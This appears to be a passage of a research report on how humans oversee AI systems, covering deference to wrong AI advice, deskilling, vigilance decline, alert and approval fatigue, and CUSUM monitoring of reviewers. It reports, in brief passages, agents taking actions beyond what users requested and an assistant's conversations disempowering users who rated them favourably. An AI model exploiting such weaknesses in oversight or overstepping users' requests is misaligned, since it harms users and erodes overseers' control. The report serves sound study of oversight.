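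Alternatively, the readers may have required more evidence before recalling anyone in the second round. Every reader saw the cases first without AI and then with it, so the study can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of a second reading. Having half the readers start with the AI would have helped. The eye-tracking results are consistent with less careful searching, but the change was too small to account for so many missed cancers on its own. On cancers that the AI had missed, readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without it.

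### Harsh grades and rejected ideas

People sometimes defer to a machine on one kind of mistake but not another. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed education experts student work with a deliberately wrong score. They randomly varied whether the score was too harsh or too lenient, and whether it was labeled as a person's or an AI's. The work and the score were otherwise the same, so the labels could not reflect a real difference in quality.

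Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes a study of more than 1,300 teachers from Greece. They corrected lenient scores at similar rates whether the scores were labelled as AI or human. When a score was too harsh, the AI label made them less likely to correct it and widened the gap between their mark and the accurate one by 22% relative to the human label. For example, if teachers who saw the human label left the mark 5 points too low on average, those who saw the AI label would have left it about 6.1 points too low.

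Dolan (2026) reports in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* that younger teachers, those with postgraduate qualifications and those who felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI score. Teachers also said they distrusted AI. An organisation therefore can't identify its most careful reviewers by asking who is comfortable with the technology or sceptical of it. One of the researchers suggests that people take strictness in an AI as a sign of competence.

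People assessing proposals for new ventures also followed negative advice more readily than positive advice. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social projects. According to a UMass Amherst seminar announcement, 72 experts and 156 community screeners made 3,002 decisions about 48 health projects. Some worked alone, and others received recommendations from GPT-4, with or without written reasons. In an earlier analysis of the experiment, people with AI advice were 19% more likely to agree with the AI's recommendations, especially when it recommended rejecting a project.

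Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes a newer version of the analysis. Recommendations alone improved decisions. Adding reasons made people follow the recommendations more but did not improve their decisions. People given reasons rejected more projects that an independent expert panel would have advanced, and were less likely to override the AI when it was wrong. The researchers attribute this to people reading persuasive text instead of checking the project themselves.

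This evidence is less direct than evidence from a miscalculated grade, because judging a project involves taste, so disagreeing with the panel isn't always a mistake. The earlier analysis also found that people with AI advice did better than people without it, whether or not they saw reasons, so the conclusion about reasons depends partly on how the researchers analyse the data. The safest conclusion is that a written explanation can increase agreement with the AI without improving decisions.

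The mammogram readers seem to have been reassured when the AI found nothing, so people do not always defer most to unfavorable verdicts. Testers should therefore measure deference separately for each kind of mistake. At an approval gate, wrongly rejecting a change usually wastes time, while wrongly approving one can destroy data, so the average of the two rates is a poor measure of safety.

### Finding fewer growths after using AI

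People who use AI regularly may also become worse at working without it. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because as a system does more of the work, its operator gets less practice for the moments when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents and warn that people who learn a task by using agents may never develop the skill to review the agents' work.

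Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for such a loss among 19 doctors at four centres in Poland. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen during the procedure. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The researchers compared how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous:

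| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| About three months before the AI | Not in use | 795 | 28.4% |
| About three months after | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| About three months after | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5. After the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before. A fall this large could matter to patients, because doctors with higher detection rates prevent more cancers.

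The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison group of centres that had not introduced AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The four centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. These patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex do not capture. The doctors may also have worked faster, but the study had no data on how long they spent searching.

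In the last row of the table, the doctors' detection rate with AI is 3 points lower than before the AI was introduced, although that difference could be chance. If the doctors had become worse only at searching unaided, the AI should have kept their rate at or above the old level. A change in the patients would explain a fall in both rows. So would doctors searching less carefully whether the AI was on or off, if the AI only partly made up for it.

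Even if using AI caused the decline, the study doesn't show that the doctors lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons unrelated to the AI. By the same reasoning, it would be surprising if they lost skill that quickly. They could have kept their skill but searched less carefully because they had become used to the AI's prompts. Researchers could test this by withdrawing the AI for several weeks. If detection recovered within days, reduced attention would be the more likely explanation.

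Rates fell most at the two centres where they were initially highest, which could partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The average number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the study provides no evidence that doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths. But these growths are rare, and the sample was too small to rule that out.

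Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors would work with and without AI in random order. Until someone runs one, their study justifies regularly testing operators without the system, but it does not justify assuming that everyone who uses AI will lose a fifth of their ability to detect faults. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* goes further and argues that employers should require regular practice without AI, as pilots practise flying without autopilot. That would be a sensible precaution if the skill is hard to regain, but the essay does not test whether such practice works.

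### People who ignore good advice

Some people make the opposite mistake and reject advice that would have helped them. This is called algorithm aversion, a term from experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published in 2015. People in those experiments who had watched a forecasting model make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. The student quality inspectors made a similar mistake when they contradicted a classification system that outperformed them, whether or not they disliked it.

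*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. Showing them the predictions did not improve their performance on average, while giving them more information about the patient did. The radiologists also treated their own information and the AI's prediction as statistically independent, although the two overlap.

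The second mistake can make people too confident when the AI agrees with them. Suppose a radiologist starts with even odds that a patient has a disease, and a shadow on the scan raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. The AI gives the same odds based on the same shadow. If its prediction adds no new information, the probability should stay at 80%. A radiologist who treats the prediction as independent evidence multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 1, or 94%. Someone can therefore give an AI too little weight when it disagrees and too much when it agrees.

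Other studies found that people used AI well. In an eye-tracking study described by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer. With AI, the radiologists were more accurate overall and spent more time looking at areas that contained real lesions. The study found no difference in average reading time. *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, by the breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane, describes another study in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists.

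These findings are consistent with the experiments on wrong advice. A system that is usually right can improve average results while making people worse on the cases it gets wrong, as Skitka's aid did. Experiments that deliberately include many AI mistakes are good for measuring deference but poor for measuring the overall effect of using the system. Deference to wrong outputs is hard to detect in average results from ordinary cases, because rare failures barely change the average.

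The same reviewer can also rely on an AI too much in some cases and too little in others. Suppose a reviewer initially disagrees with an AI on 100 cases, and the AI is right on 80 of them. The reviewer switches to the AI's answer on 56 of those 80 and on 12 of the 20 where it is wrong. The reviewer has then ignored good advice 24 times and followed bad advice 12 times. Urging the reviewer to trust the AI less would probably lead them to follow less bad advice but ignore more good advice, so they need a better way to tell which advice is wrong.

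### When people resist wrong advice

Experience helped the mammogram readers but did not make them reliable. The teachers' results show that people who are more qualified and more confident with technology can defer more. Relevant knowledge probably matters more than seniority. According to Mitchell and colleagues, experienced software developers also rely on agents too much, especially when writing code in a language they don't know well.

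Like Mitchell and colleagues, Pesapane recommends making a first judgement before seeing the AI's result. He also suggests noting every disagreement in one line, which over a year would show where the system fails in a particular department. The notes would not capture cases where the radiologist and the system made the same mistake.

Training worked best in Skitka's experiment when it described the specific errors people make, but even then participants followed more than two of the six wrong directives. Time on task and workload also affect deference. No remedy in these studies eliminated it, so organisations should test whether a safeguard reduces deference in their own work before relying on it.

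### What ordinary logs would have shown

Most of these experimenters detected deference because they already knew the right answer. An organisation's everyday records would have been much less informative:

| Study | What the researchers measured | What ordinary records would probably have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Skitka | Events missed and wrong directives followed | Both kinds of error, if someone compared the instrument readings with the responses |
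| Dratsch and colleagues | Correct ratings after right and wrong suggestions | Agreement with the system, but not which suggestions were wrong |
| Taib and colleagues | Cancers found and healthy women cleared, with and without AI | Fewer recalls at first, with the missed cancers appearing only later |
| Goulas and colleagues | Distance of the revised mark from the accurate one | Fewer or smaller corrections, as if the AI's grades were good |
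| Lane and colleagues | Agreement with the AI and with an expert panel | More agreement and more rejections, but not which rejections were mistakes |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Adenomas found without AI, before and after its introduction | The fall itself, but not its cause |

The colonoscopy centres' records showed the decline because they included detection rates from before the AI was introduced and from later days when it was off. A centre that used the AI for every patient could only have compared the 25.3% rate with the old 28.4%, and might have blamed ordinary variation. Organisations that test a checker's influence by withholding its verdicts should therefore also record how well reviewers perform before they introduce the checker.

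Organisations have a reason not to treat high user satisfaction as a sign that users are still judging for themselves. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study by Sharma and colleagues of real conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. The study identified patterns of disempowerment, in which users' actions, beliefs or values became less well aligned with reality, and users rated these conversations favourably. The study can't show what the same people would have believed or done without Claude, since people who already held unrealistic beliefs may have sought out these conversations.

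## How fatigue, workload and rare errors weaken review

A reviewer may catch a wrong output early in a shift and approve a similar one later. By late afternoon, a developer supervising a coding agent may have watched it for six hours, answered 150 prompts, dismissed 30 needless warnings and met one real fault. Time on task, accumulated load, repeated false alarms and the rarity of real faults could each make the developer less likely to catch the next fault. The log would show much the same thing in each case, namely more approvals and perhaps shorter reviews. To separate the causes, an organisation has to compare situations in which they differ:

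| Possible cause | Comparison that helps to isolate it |
|---|---|
| Time on task | 40 reviews in one hour and 40 in four hours |
| Accumulated load | 20 reviews in two hours and 100 in two hours |
| Repeated false alarms | A warning that has often been wrong and a new one, on the same day |
| Rarity of faults | Periods with one planted fault in 20 outputs and one in 200 |

Changing either the time or the number of reviews also changes the pace, so an analyst needs both comparisons. The cases must also be similar, because the dispute over parole judges showed that the effects of case order can easily be mistaken for fatigue.

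### Mackworth's clock and the vigilance decrement

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began investigating why British airborne radar operators missed German submarines. In his best-known laboratory task, people watched a pointer move round a clock face in small steps and reported its rare double steps. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) says he found that people detected fewer signals after the first half hour, whether watching or listening. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

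Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and have disagreed about its cause for more than sixty years. People may become less able to tell signals from noise (lower sensitivity), need more evidence before they report a signal (a stricter response criterion), or briefly stop paying attention (lapses).

Two papers from 1963 reached opposite conclusions. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that people adopted a stricter criterion for reporting signals, although detections did not decline in their experiments. Jane Mackworth and a colleague found that sensitivity to signals fell even when people had to choose between alternatives, a design in which a general reluctance to report signals could not affect the result.

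Klein and Feltmate describe several attempts to reconcile such results. In 1979 Raja Parasuraman argued that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a remembered standard. A later meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions by See and colleagues found that sensitivity fell in most of them, including many with slower tasks. Thomson and colleagues objected that modern vigilance tasks are often so easy that people make almost no false alarms, which can make a stricter criterion look like a loss of sensitivity.

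A reviewer's record could mislead an analyst in the same way. Suppose a reviewer's hit rate drops from 80% in the first hour to 60% in the last, and they wrongly reject none of the 50 good outputs they see in each hour. Because d′ can't be calculated from a rate of zero, analysts often substitute half an error, which here means 1%. The estimated d′ then falls from 3.2 to 2.6. But the true false-alarm rate may have dropped from 1% to 0.2%, and 50 outputs are too few to reveal that change. In that case, the reviewer's sensitivity has hardly changed, but they have become more reluctant to reject anything.

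### Modelling lapses of attention

Hit and false-alarm rates are only two numbers, too few to estimate sensitivity, criterion, lapses and guesses separately. In 2021 Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani proposed varying the strength of the signal and plotting how often people respond at each strength. The plot is usually an S-shaped curve. A stricter criterion shifts the curve sideways, and lower sensitivity makes it less steep. Lapses lower the top of the curve, because someone who isn't attending misses even an obvious signal.

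Their own data showed a stricter criterion, more lapses and some loss of sensitivity. Later studies using the method have mostly found the stricter criterion and the lapses, but no loss of sensitivity. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate* reanalysed data from 553 people on a different task and identified these two changes as the general mechanisms of the decline in vigilance. *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* tested 356 people under conditions designed to strain them, with 40 judgements a minute on images obscured by moving noise. It found decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity, and traced the apparent loss in an earlier study to a badly specified model.

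Those tasks involved judging simple images, but an operator of an AI system usually reads text or numbers. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley came closer to this in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, where 180 people played the part of a cybersecurity officer. Every 1.5 seconds the screen showed a set of four three-digit readings, which averaged about 490 for normal activity and 510 for malicious activity. One set in five was malicious. For 12 minutes, participants pressed a key whenever they thought they saw a malicious set.

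| | First four minutes | Last four minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of judgements made during a lapse | 5% | 7% |
| Chance of guessing "malicious" during a lapse | 70% | 56% |
| Error in estimating the average reading (standard deviation) | 8.7 | 8.0 |

The criterion did not change, and participants became slightly better at estimating the readings. This improvement partly offset the lapses, so the hit rate fell by only about one percentage point, which could have been chance. An organisation that tracked only the hit rate would have missed the increase in inattention. But the increase was small, and a 12-minute session can't show what happens over a working day.

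Klein and Feltmate think it would be wrong to rule out lost sensitivity in all vigilance tasks. For a monitor of AI reviewers, it is safest to assume that any of the three possible causes could be responsible until a test distinguishes them.

### Testing with obvious and subtle faults

The same curves suggest how to build that test. Suppose a fresh reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of good outputs, and has a d′ of 1 for subtle faults, 2 for moderate ones and 4 for blatant ones. The table shows three ways the catch rate for moderate faults could drop from 76% to 50%. The figures come from the signal detection model, on the assumption that a reviewer who lapses approves whatever is on the screen.

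| | Good outputs rejected | Subtle faults caught | Moderate faults caught | Blatant faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh reviewer | 10% | 39% | 76% | Almost 100% |
| Stricter criterion | 2% | 16% | 50% | 98% |
| Lower sensitivity (d′ falls by 36%) | 10% | 26% | 50% | 90% |
| Lapses on 35% of outputs | 6.5% | 25% | 50% | 65% |

If a tester planted only moderate faults, neither the catch rate nor d′ would show which problem the reviewer had. For the reviewer who lapses, the usual formula would show d′ falling from 2.0 to 1.5, even though they judged the outputs they actually read as well as before. The tester can tell the problems apart by also planting blatant faults, which an attentive reviewer should almost never miss.

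The remedy depends on why reviewers miss errors. If they have come to require too much evidence before flagging an error, instructions or incentives may correct this. If they have become less able to tell errors from correct work, more time or better information may compensate. Lapses in attention call for breaks, interruptions or less monotonous work.

Mackworth's findings also apply more directly to operators who watch an agent work without an approval gate than to those who review its proposals at one. The double step on his clock was gone in a moment, whereas a proposal at a gate stays on the screen until someone answers it. In a 1971 review that Klein and Feltmate describe, Broadbent concluded that detection does not decline over time when signals remain visible. At a gate, a lapse is more likely to mean that the operator clicks "accept" without reading the proposal.

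### When faults are rare

Reviewers can miss faults from the start of a shift simply because the faults are rare. In experiments published in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. When they reduced the share of images containing one from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Real faults can be even rarer, and *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the number of cancers at three or four for every 1,000 women screened in North America. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found this rise in misses at low prevalence in radiologists and airport screeners.

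In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much stronger evidence before reporting one, and this criterion rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not change reliably (0.13 standard deviations, 95% interval −0.11 to 0.37). The true shift in criterion is probably smaller than 1.8, because the largest shifts came from small studies and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons. Few of the experiments used targets rarer than 1%, so they provide little evidence about a fault that appears once in 10,000 outputs.

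A stricter criterion can be a reasonable response to rarity. If p is the share of outputs that are bad, the threshold that minimises the expected cost of mistakes is

threshold = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a wrong rejection ÷ cost of a miss)]

measured from the centre of the bell curve for good outputs. Take a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who considers both mistakes equally costly. When half the outputs are bad, the best threshold catches 84% of them. When 1% are bad, it catches only 10%, because a lower threshold would add more wrong rejections than it prevented misses. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a wrong rejection, the best threshold at 1% is back where it was, and the reviewer should again catch 84%. A reviewer who misses most rare faults may therefore be fully attentive but working to the wrong costs.

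Feedback can make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was about one standard deviation larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. If a coding agent's tests pass after almost every approval, they may have a similar effect on the reviewer.

Another explanation for missing rare targets is that long runs without one are boring. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays each. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the searches, people reported whether they had been thinking about the task or something else. They missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most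 of the analyses the target's rarity explained little more about the misses once mind wandering was taken into account.

Dewis and colleagues still believe that rarity has some direct effect, partly because their best models did only slightly better than the others and partly because much earlier work points to one. They also did not control when people's minds wandered, so a third factor such as tiredness could have caused both the wandering and the misses. Both explanations can hold if a reviewer who rarely sees a fault demands more evidence and also pays attention less often.

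*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people search fewer objects and decide faster that nothing is there. In the experiment by Dewis and colleagues, mind wandering made those decisions slightly slower. A reviewer affected by both could have a normal average review time, so review times would not clearly show either problem.

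The effect is also hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including having two people search together and forcing people to slow down. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and this also increased false alarms. A team reviewing an agent's work could try the equivalent by starting each session with a short practice set in which half the outputs are faulty. It should measure how many good outputs reviewers reject as well as how many faulty ones they catch, since the practice would probably increase both.

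### Warnings that keep coming back

Reviewers may also stop responding to warnings, a problem that hospitals call alert fatigue. Frequent false alarms are a common explanation. According to figures from the security company Vectra AI, cited in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026), security teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day and report that 83% are false. Ignoring a type of alert that is nearly always false is a sensible way to save time, but a reviewer who does so will miss the rare true one.

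Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested whether workload or the alerts themselves were responsible for alert fatigue. They analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City, who had received almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and about 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. About a quarter of the reminders a typical clinician received were repeats, meaning that the clinician got the same alert for the same patient within a year.

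| Difference between clinicians | Change in the rate of accepting reminders |
|---|---|
| 100 more patient visits a year | No reliable change (+1%) |
| One more reminder per visit | −30% |
| Repeats make up 5 percentage points more of the reminders | −10% |

These results favour repetition and crowded visits over sheer workload as the explanation. However, visits per year is a crude measure of workload, since a clinician with a low yearly total may still work two frantic days a week. Low acceptance could also cause some of the repetition, because a reminder that a clinician ignores may come back at the patient's next visit.

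Ancker and colleagues also examined whether clinicians respond less to new alerts over time. They followed six newly launched reminders, using monthly data from 46 clinicians, and found no pattern of decline. In an earlier study that they cite, responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial did decline, from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. An alert's age alone may therefore matter less than whether it remains useful. The drug warnings could not show whether responses decline over time, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them and the rate could hardly fall further.

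The clinicians may have been right to ignore the reminders. There were more than a million alerts, too many for the researchers to check for relevance. That check is easier for a team whose coding agent repeats the same warning before every test run. The team can remove the repeats for a random group of operators and see whether they respond more often to the remaining warnings. It should also plant a few faults that deserve a warning, to find out whether the extra responses are to warnings that matter.

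### A reviewer with a fixed capacity

Operators of AI agents face a related problem, approval fatigue, in which answering many permission prompts makes them approve later ones with less thought. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Emre Turan models an approval gate whose reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of reviews and then declines. With ℓ for the number of reviews so far and C for the reviewer's capacity, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

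r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. The chance of catching one then falls to 80% at the 35th review, 50% at the 50th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied this to 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, of which 83 were dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. Fixed rules scored the clear cases for risk and a language model scored the rest. Actions that scored above a threshold went to the reviewer, and the others ran automatically. Lowering the threshold means that fewer dangerous actions run unseen, but it also tires the reviewer sooner. The simulation found the share of actions to send for review that let the fewest dangerous ones through:

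| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to send for review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

On these figures, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 does better reviewing 80 of the 125 actions than reviewing all of them. 42% of the dangerous actions still get through, because the risk scores are poor on this deliberately difficult set.

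Turan assumed the decline in the formula rather than measuring any reviewer's fatigue, and acknowledges that a best share below 100% follows from that assumption. The labels for dangerous actions are one author's judgements. The three "reviewers" whose disagreement Turan measured were language models playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded person, and Turan did not use them to establish the fatigue curve.

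The result also depends on the reviewer never recovering. If breaks fully restored the reviewer, someone with a capacity of 25 could review all 125 actions in five batches and miss nothing, so sending everything for review would be best. The assumption that a fresh reviewer catches everything is also too generous. Participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues resolved little more than a quarter of silent defects in their first round. The model still shows that an organisation needs to measure how quickly its reviewers decline, how well they recover, and how many dangerous actions its automatic filter lets through.

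Measuring the decline would require planting faults at random positions in the queue and comparing catch rates for, say, the first 25 reviews and the next 25. Conklin and colleagues suggest estimating a reviewer's capacity from the surroundings instead. On a submarine, for example, software could treat the crew member watching for cyberattacks as overloaded when many other vessels are nearby or the boat is manoeuvring often. They hypothesise that reviewing is worse under these conditions, but have not tested this.

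### Fewer prompts

If approval fatigue is the problem, asking less often should help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three ways of asking. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

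One group approved or rejected every action. A second group saw only ten actions, because a language model had already allowed the other eight, which were harmless. A third group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Every action | Model filters first | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
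| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Excessive actions approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent on decisions and rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who set their own rules blocked a smaller share of excessive actions than people who answered every prompt. The difference was about 20 percentage points after adjustment for the action and its order. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so they still had to make most decisions when prompted. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 when asked. They still felt about as much in control as the other groups did.

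The comparison between the first two groups tests prompt frequency more directly, because both groups saw all seven excessive actions. Removing eight harmless prompts raised the share of excessive actions from 39% to 70% but did not raise the blocking rate, so there was no sign that seeing fewer prompts or a higher share of excessive actions helped.

However, Yan's experiment was too short to rule out a benefit in real work. The session took about 11 minutes, and 18 prompts may not tire anyone. Nothing real was at stake, and some of the excessive actions were arguably helpful, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of people allowed even in the group that saw every prompt. The approval rate in the group with rules also leaves out actions that people had already banned. The experiment does show that a falling number of prompts is not evidence of better protection.

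A fair test over a working day would randomly assign operators to see either all proposals or only the riskier ones selected by a filter, and plant the same faults for both groups. It would also have to count faults in the proposals that the filter allowed automatically. If operators catch 70% of faults when they see every proposal, but the filter sends them only 85% of the faults and they catch 80% of those, the filtered system catches 68% overall, which is slightly worse than full review.

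### Breaks and rotation

The evidence for breaks is older and more encouraging. Besides Mackworth's half-hour rest, Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which people watched a clock for double steps while responding to flashes of light. Without interruptions, they gradually detected fewer double steps and responded more slowly to the flashes. A 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced both effects. In another study, people responded faster after an interruption 40 minutes into the task, and a longer interruption helped more.

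These experiments used simple signals, so they don't establish how often someone reviewing an agent's code should take a break. They also didn't test rotation, in which reviewers swap places or move to other work. Rotation would limit how long each person works on the task and how many reviews they do, but the incoming reviewer would have to learn what the agent had been doing and might miss a fault that depended on an earlier step. Faults would also still be rare, and warnings would be no more accurate.

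An organisation can test whether breaks help its reviewers by scheduling the breaks at random times and planting faults of matched difficulty shortly before and after. For comparison, it should plant faults at the same points in sessions without a break. If reviewers catch more blatant faults after a break, lapses in attention were probably part of the problem. If they still miss subtle faults and almost never reject a good output, the team should next look at how rare faults are and how serious reviewers think a miss would be.

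## Detecting a lasting loss of operator control

Better scheduling may be enough if a reviewer's catch rate recovers after a break, but a rate that stays low for weeks may indicate a lasting loss of operator control, with more faults getting through every week. An organisation wants to detect such a loss early enough to act, without investigating someone each time they have a bad day. These aims conflict because an alarm that needs less evidence goes off sooner after a real change, but also more often when nothing has changed.

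### Control charts

Industrial engineers use control charts to separate ordinary variation from changes that have a specific cause. The analyst calculates a measure's mean and standard deviation over the baseline period, draws limits three standard deviations above and below the mean, and investigates any later result outside them.

Suppose an operator normally catches 80% of planted errors and gets 30 of them a month. The standard deviation of the monthly rate is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 30), or 7.3 percentage points, so the lower limit is 58% and the alarm goes off at 17 catches or fewer. If the operator's true rate is still 80%, the alarm will go off in only about one month in 320. It will go off in 82% of months if the true rate has fallen to 50%, but in only 22% if it has fallen to 65%.

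The chart is slow to detect the smaller decline because it tests each month separately. Three months at 65% are much stronger evidence of a decline than one, but no single month crosses the limit. The alarm also can't go off until the month ends. Woodall and Steiner warn in *Debate* that pooling surgeons' cases over a period can similarly delay detecting a change in a surgeon's performance.

### A cumulative sum on planted errors

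A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence after every test. E. S. Page developed the method for industry in 1954. Each result gets a score, and the analyst keeps a running total that can't go below zero:

new sum = max(0, old sum + score)

score = ln(probability of the result after a decline ÷ probability of the result normally)

To test a normal catch rate of 80% against a reduced rate of 50%, a miss scores ln(0.5 ÷ 0.2) = +0.92 and a catch scores ln(0.5 ÷ 0.8) = −0.47. With the alarm at 2.5, one run of tests might look like this:

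| Test | Result | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Catch | 0 |
| 2 | Miss | 0.92 |
| 3 | Catch | 0.45 |
| 4 | Miss | 1.36 |
| 5 | Miss | 2.28 |
| 6 | Catch | 1.81 |
| 7 | Miss | 2.73 (alarm) |

Three misses in a row would also set off the alarm, since they add up to 2.75. The floor at zero stops past success from hiding a new decline. While the operator catches 80%, the scores average −0.19, so without a floor the sum would be near −19 after 100 tests. If the catch rate then fell to 50%, the sum would take almost 90 more tests to get back to zero.

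After a real fall to 50%, the sum rises by about 0.22 per test on average. Dividing 2.5 by 0.22 gives an estimate of roughly eleven tests before the alarm. The true average is slightly lower, about 9.5, because the floor stops some catches from reducing the sum.

To find out how often the alarm would go off for no reason, the analyst can simulate an operator who always catches 80%. A computer draws random catches and misses at that rate, counts the tests until the alarm, and repeats this thousands of times. The average count is the false-alarm interval. The analyst then tries different alarm levels until the interval is acceptable:

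| Alarm level | Average tests before a false alarm | Average tests to detect a fall to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | About 91 | About 9.5 |
| 3.5 | About 250 | About 13.5 |

Raising the level to 3.5 delays detection by four tests but prevents almost two-thirds of the false alarms. A team of 20 operators who each get ten planted errors a month would have a false alarm a little less than once a month instead of about twice a month.

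The delay in days depends on how often the tests come. At ten a month, 9.5 tests take about a month. The doctor who saw one planted error in every thousand email drafts would need about 190 working days, or nine months, which is too slow to protect patients. A smaller decline also takes longer to detect. With the alarm set at 2.5, detecting a fall to 65% takes about 20 tests.

The same method works for scripted objections, if the analyst scores each one by whether the system complied for the rest of the task.

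### Review times and repeated tests

For measurements such as review time, the analyst adds up how far each result falls below the baseline mean, minus an allowance for ordinary variation. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, 2024) describes a common choice, with an allowance of half a standard deviation and an alarm when the sum passes four standard deviations. If an operator's daily average review time for routine commands is normally 10 seconds, with a standard deviation of 2, the allowance is 1 second and the alarm level is 8. If the average falls to 7 seconds, the sum rises by 2 seconds a day and passes 8 on the fifth day. A control chart with its lower limit at 4 seconds would probably take much longer to detect the change.

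Zamzmi and colleagues, mostly at the US Food and Drug Administration, compared the two methods on simulated streams of 100 medical images a day. In one simulation, the share of images of the wrong kind rose from at most 1% to between 3% and 5% after a month. The CUSUM detected the change within two days. The control chart flagged a single day about a week after the change, and the following days were back within its limits. In another test, however, the CUSUM gave several false alarms before children's X-rays began to appear among adults'.

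Running an ordinary significance test after every new result is worse than either method, because each test adds another chance of a false alarm. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) applied such a test to a language model that scores another system's outputs, rechecking the latest results after each new one. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of simulated streams in which nothing had changed. An organisation that checks a dashboard daily and investigates any "significant" drop makes the same mistake.

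Controlling false alarms can also make a method miss small changes. Li tuned the Page–Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM, on streams without change to keep its false alarms near 10%. The test then detected a small, real change, from a new version of the scoring model, in only 8% of runs. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed, unless the organisation has calculated how large a decline the method would detect.

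### Allowing for harder cases

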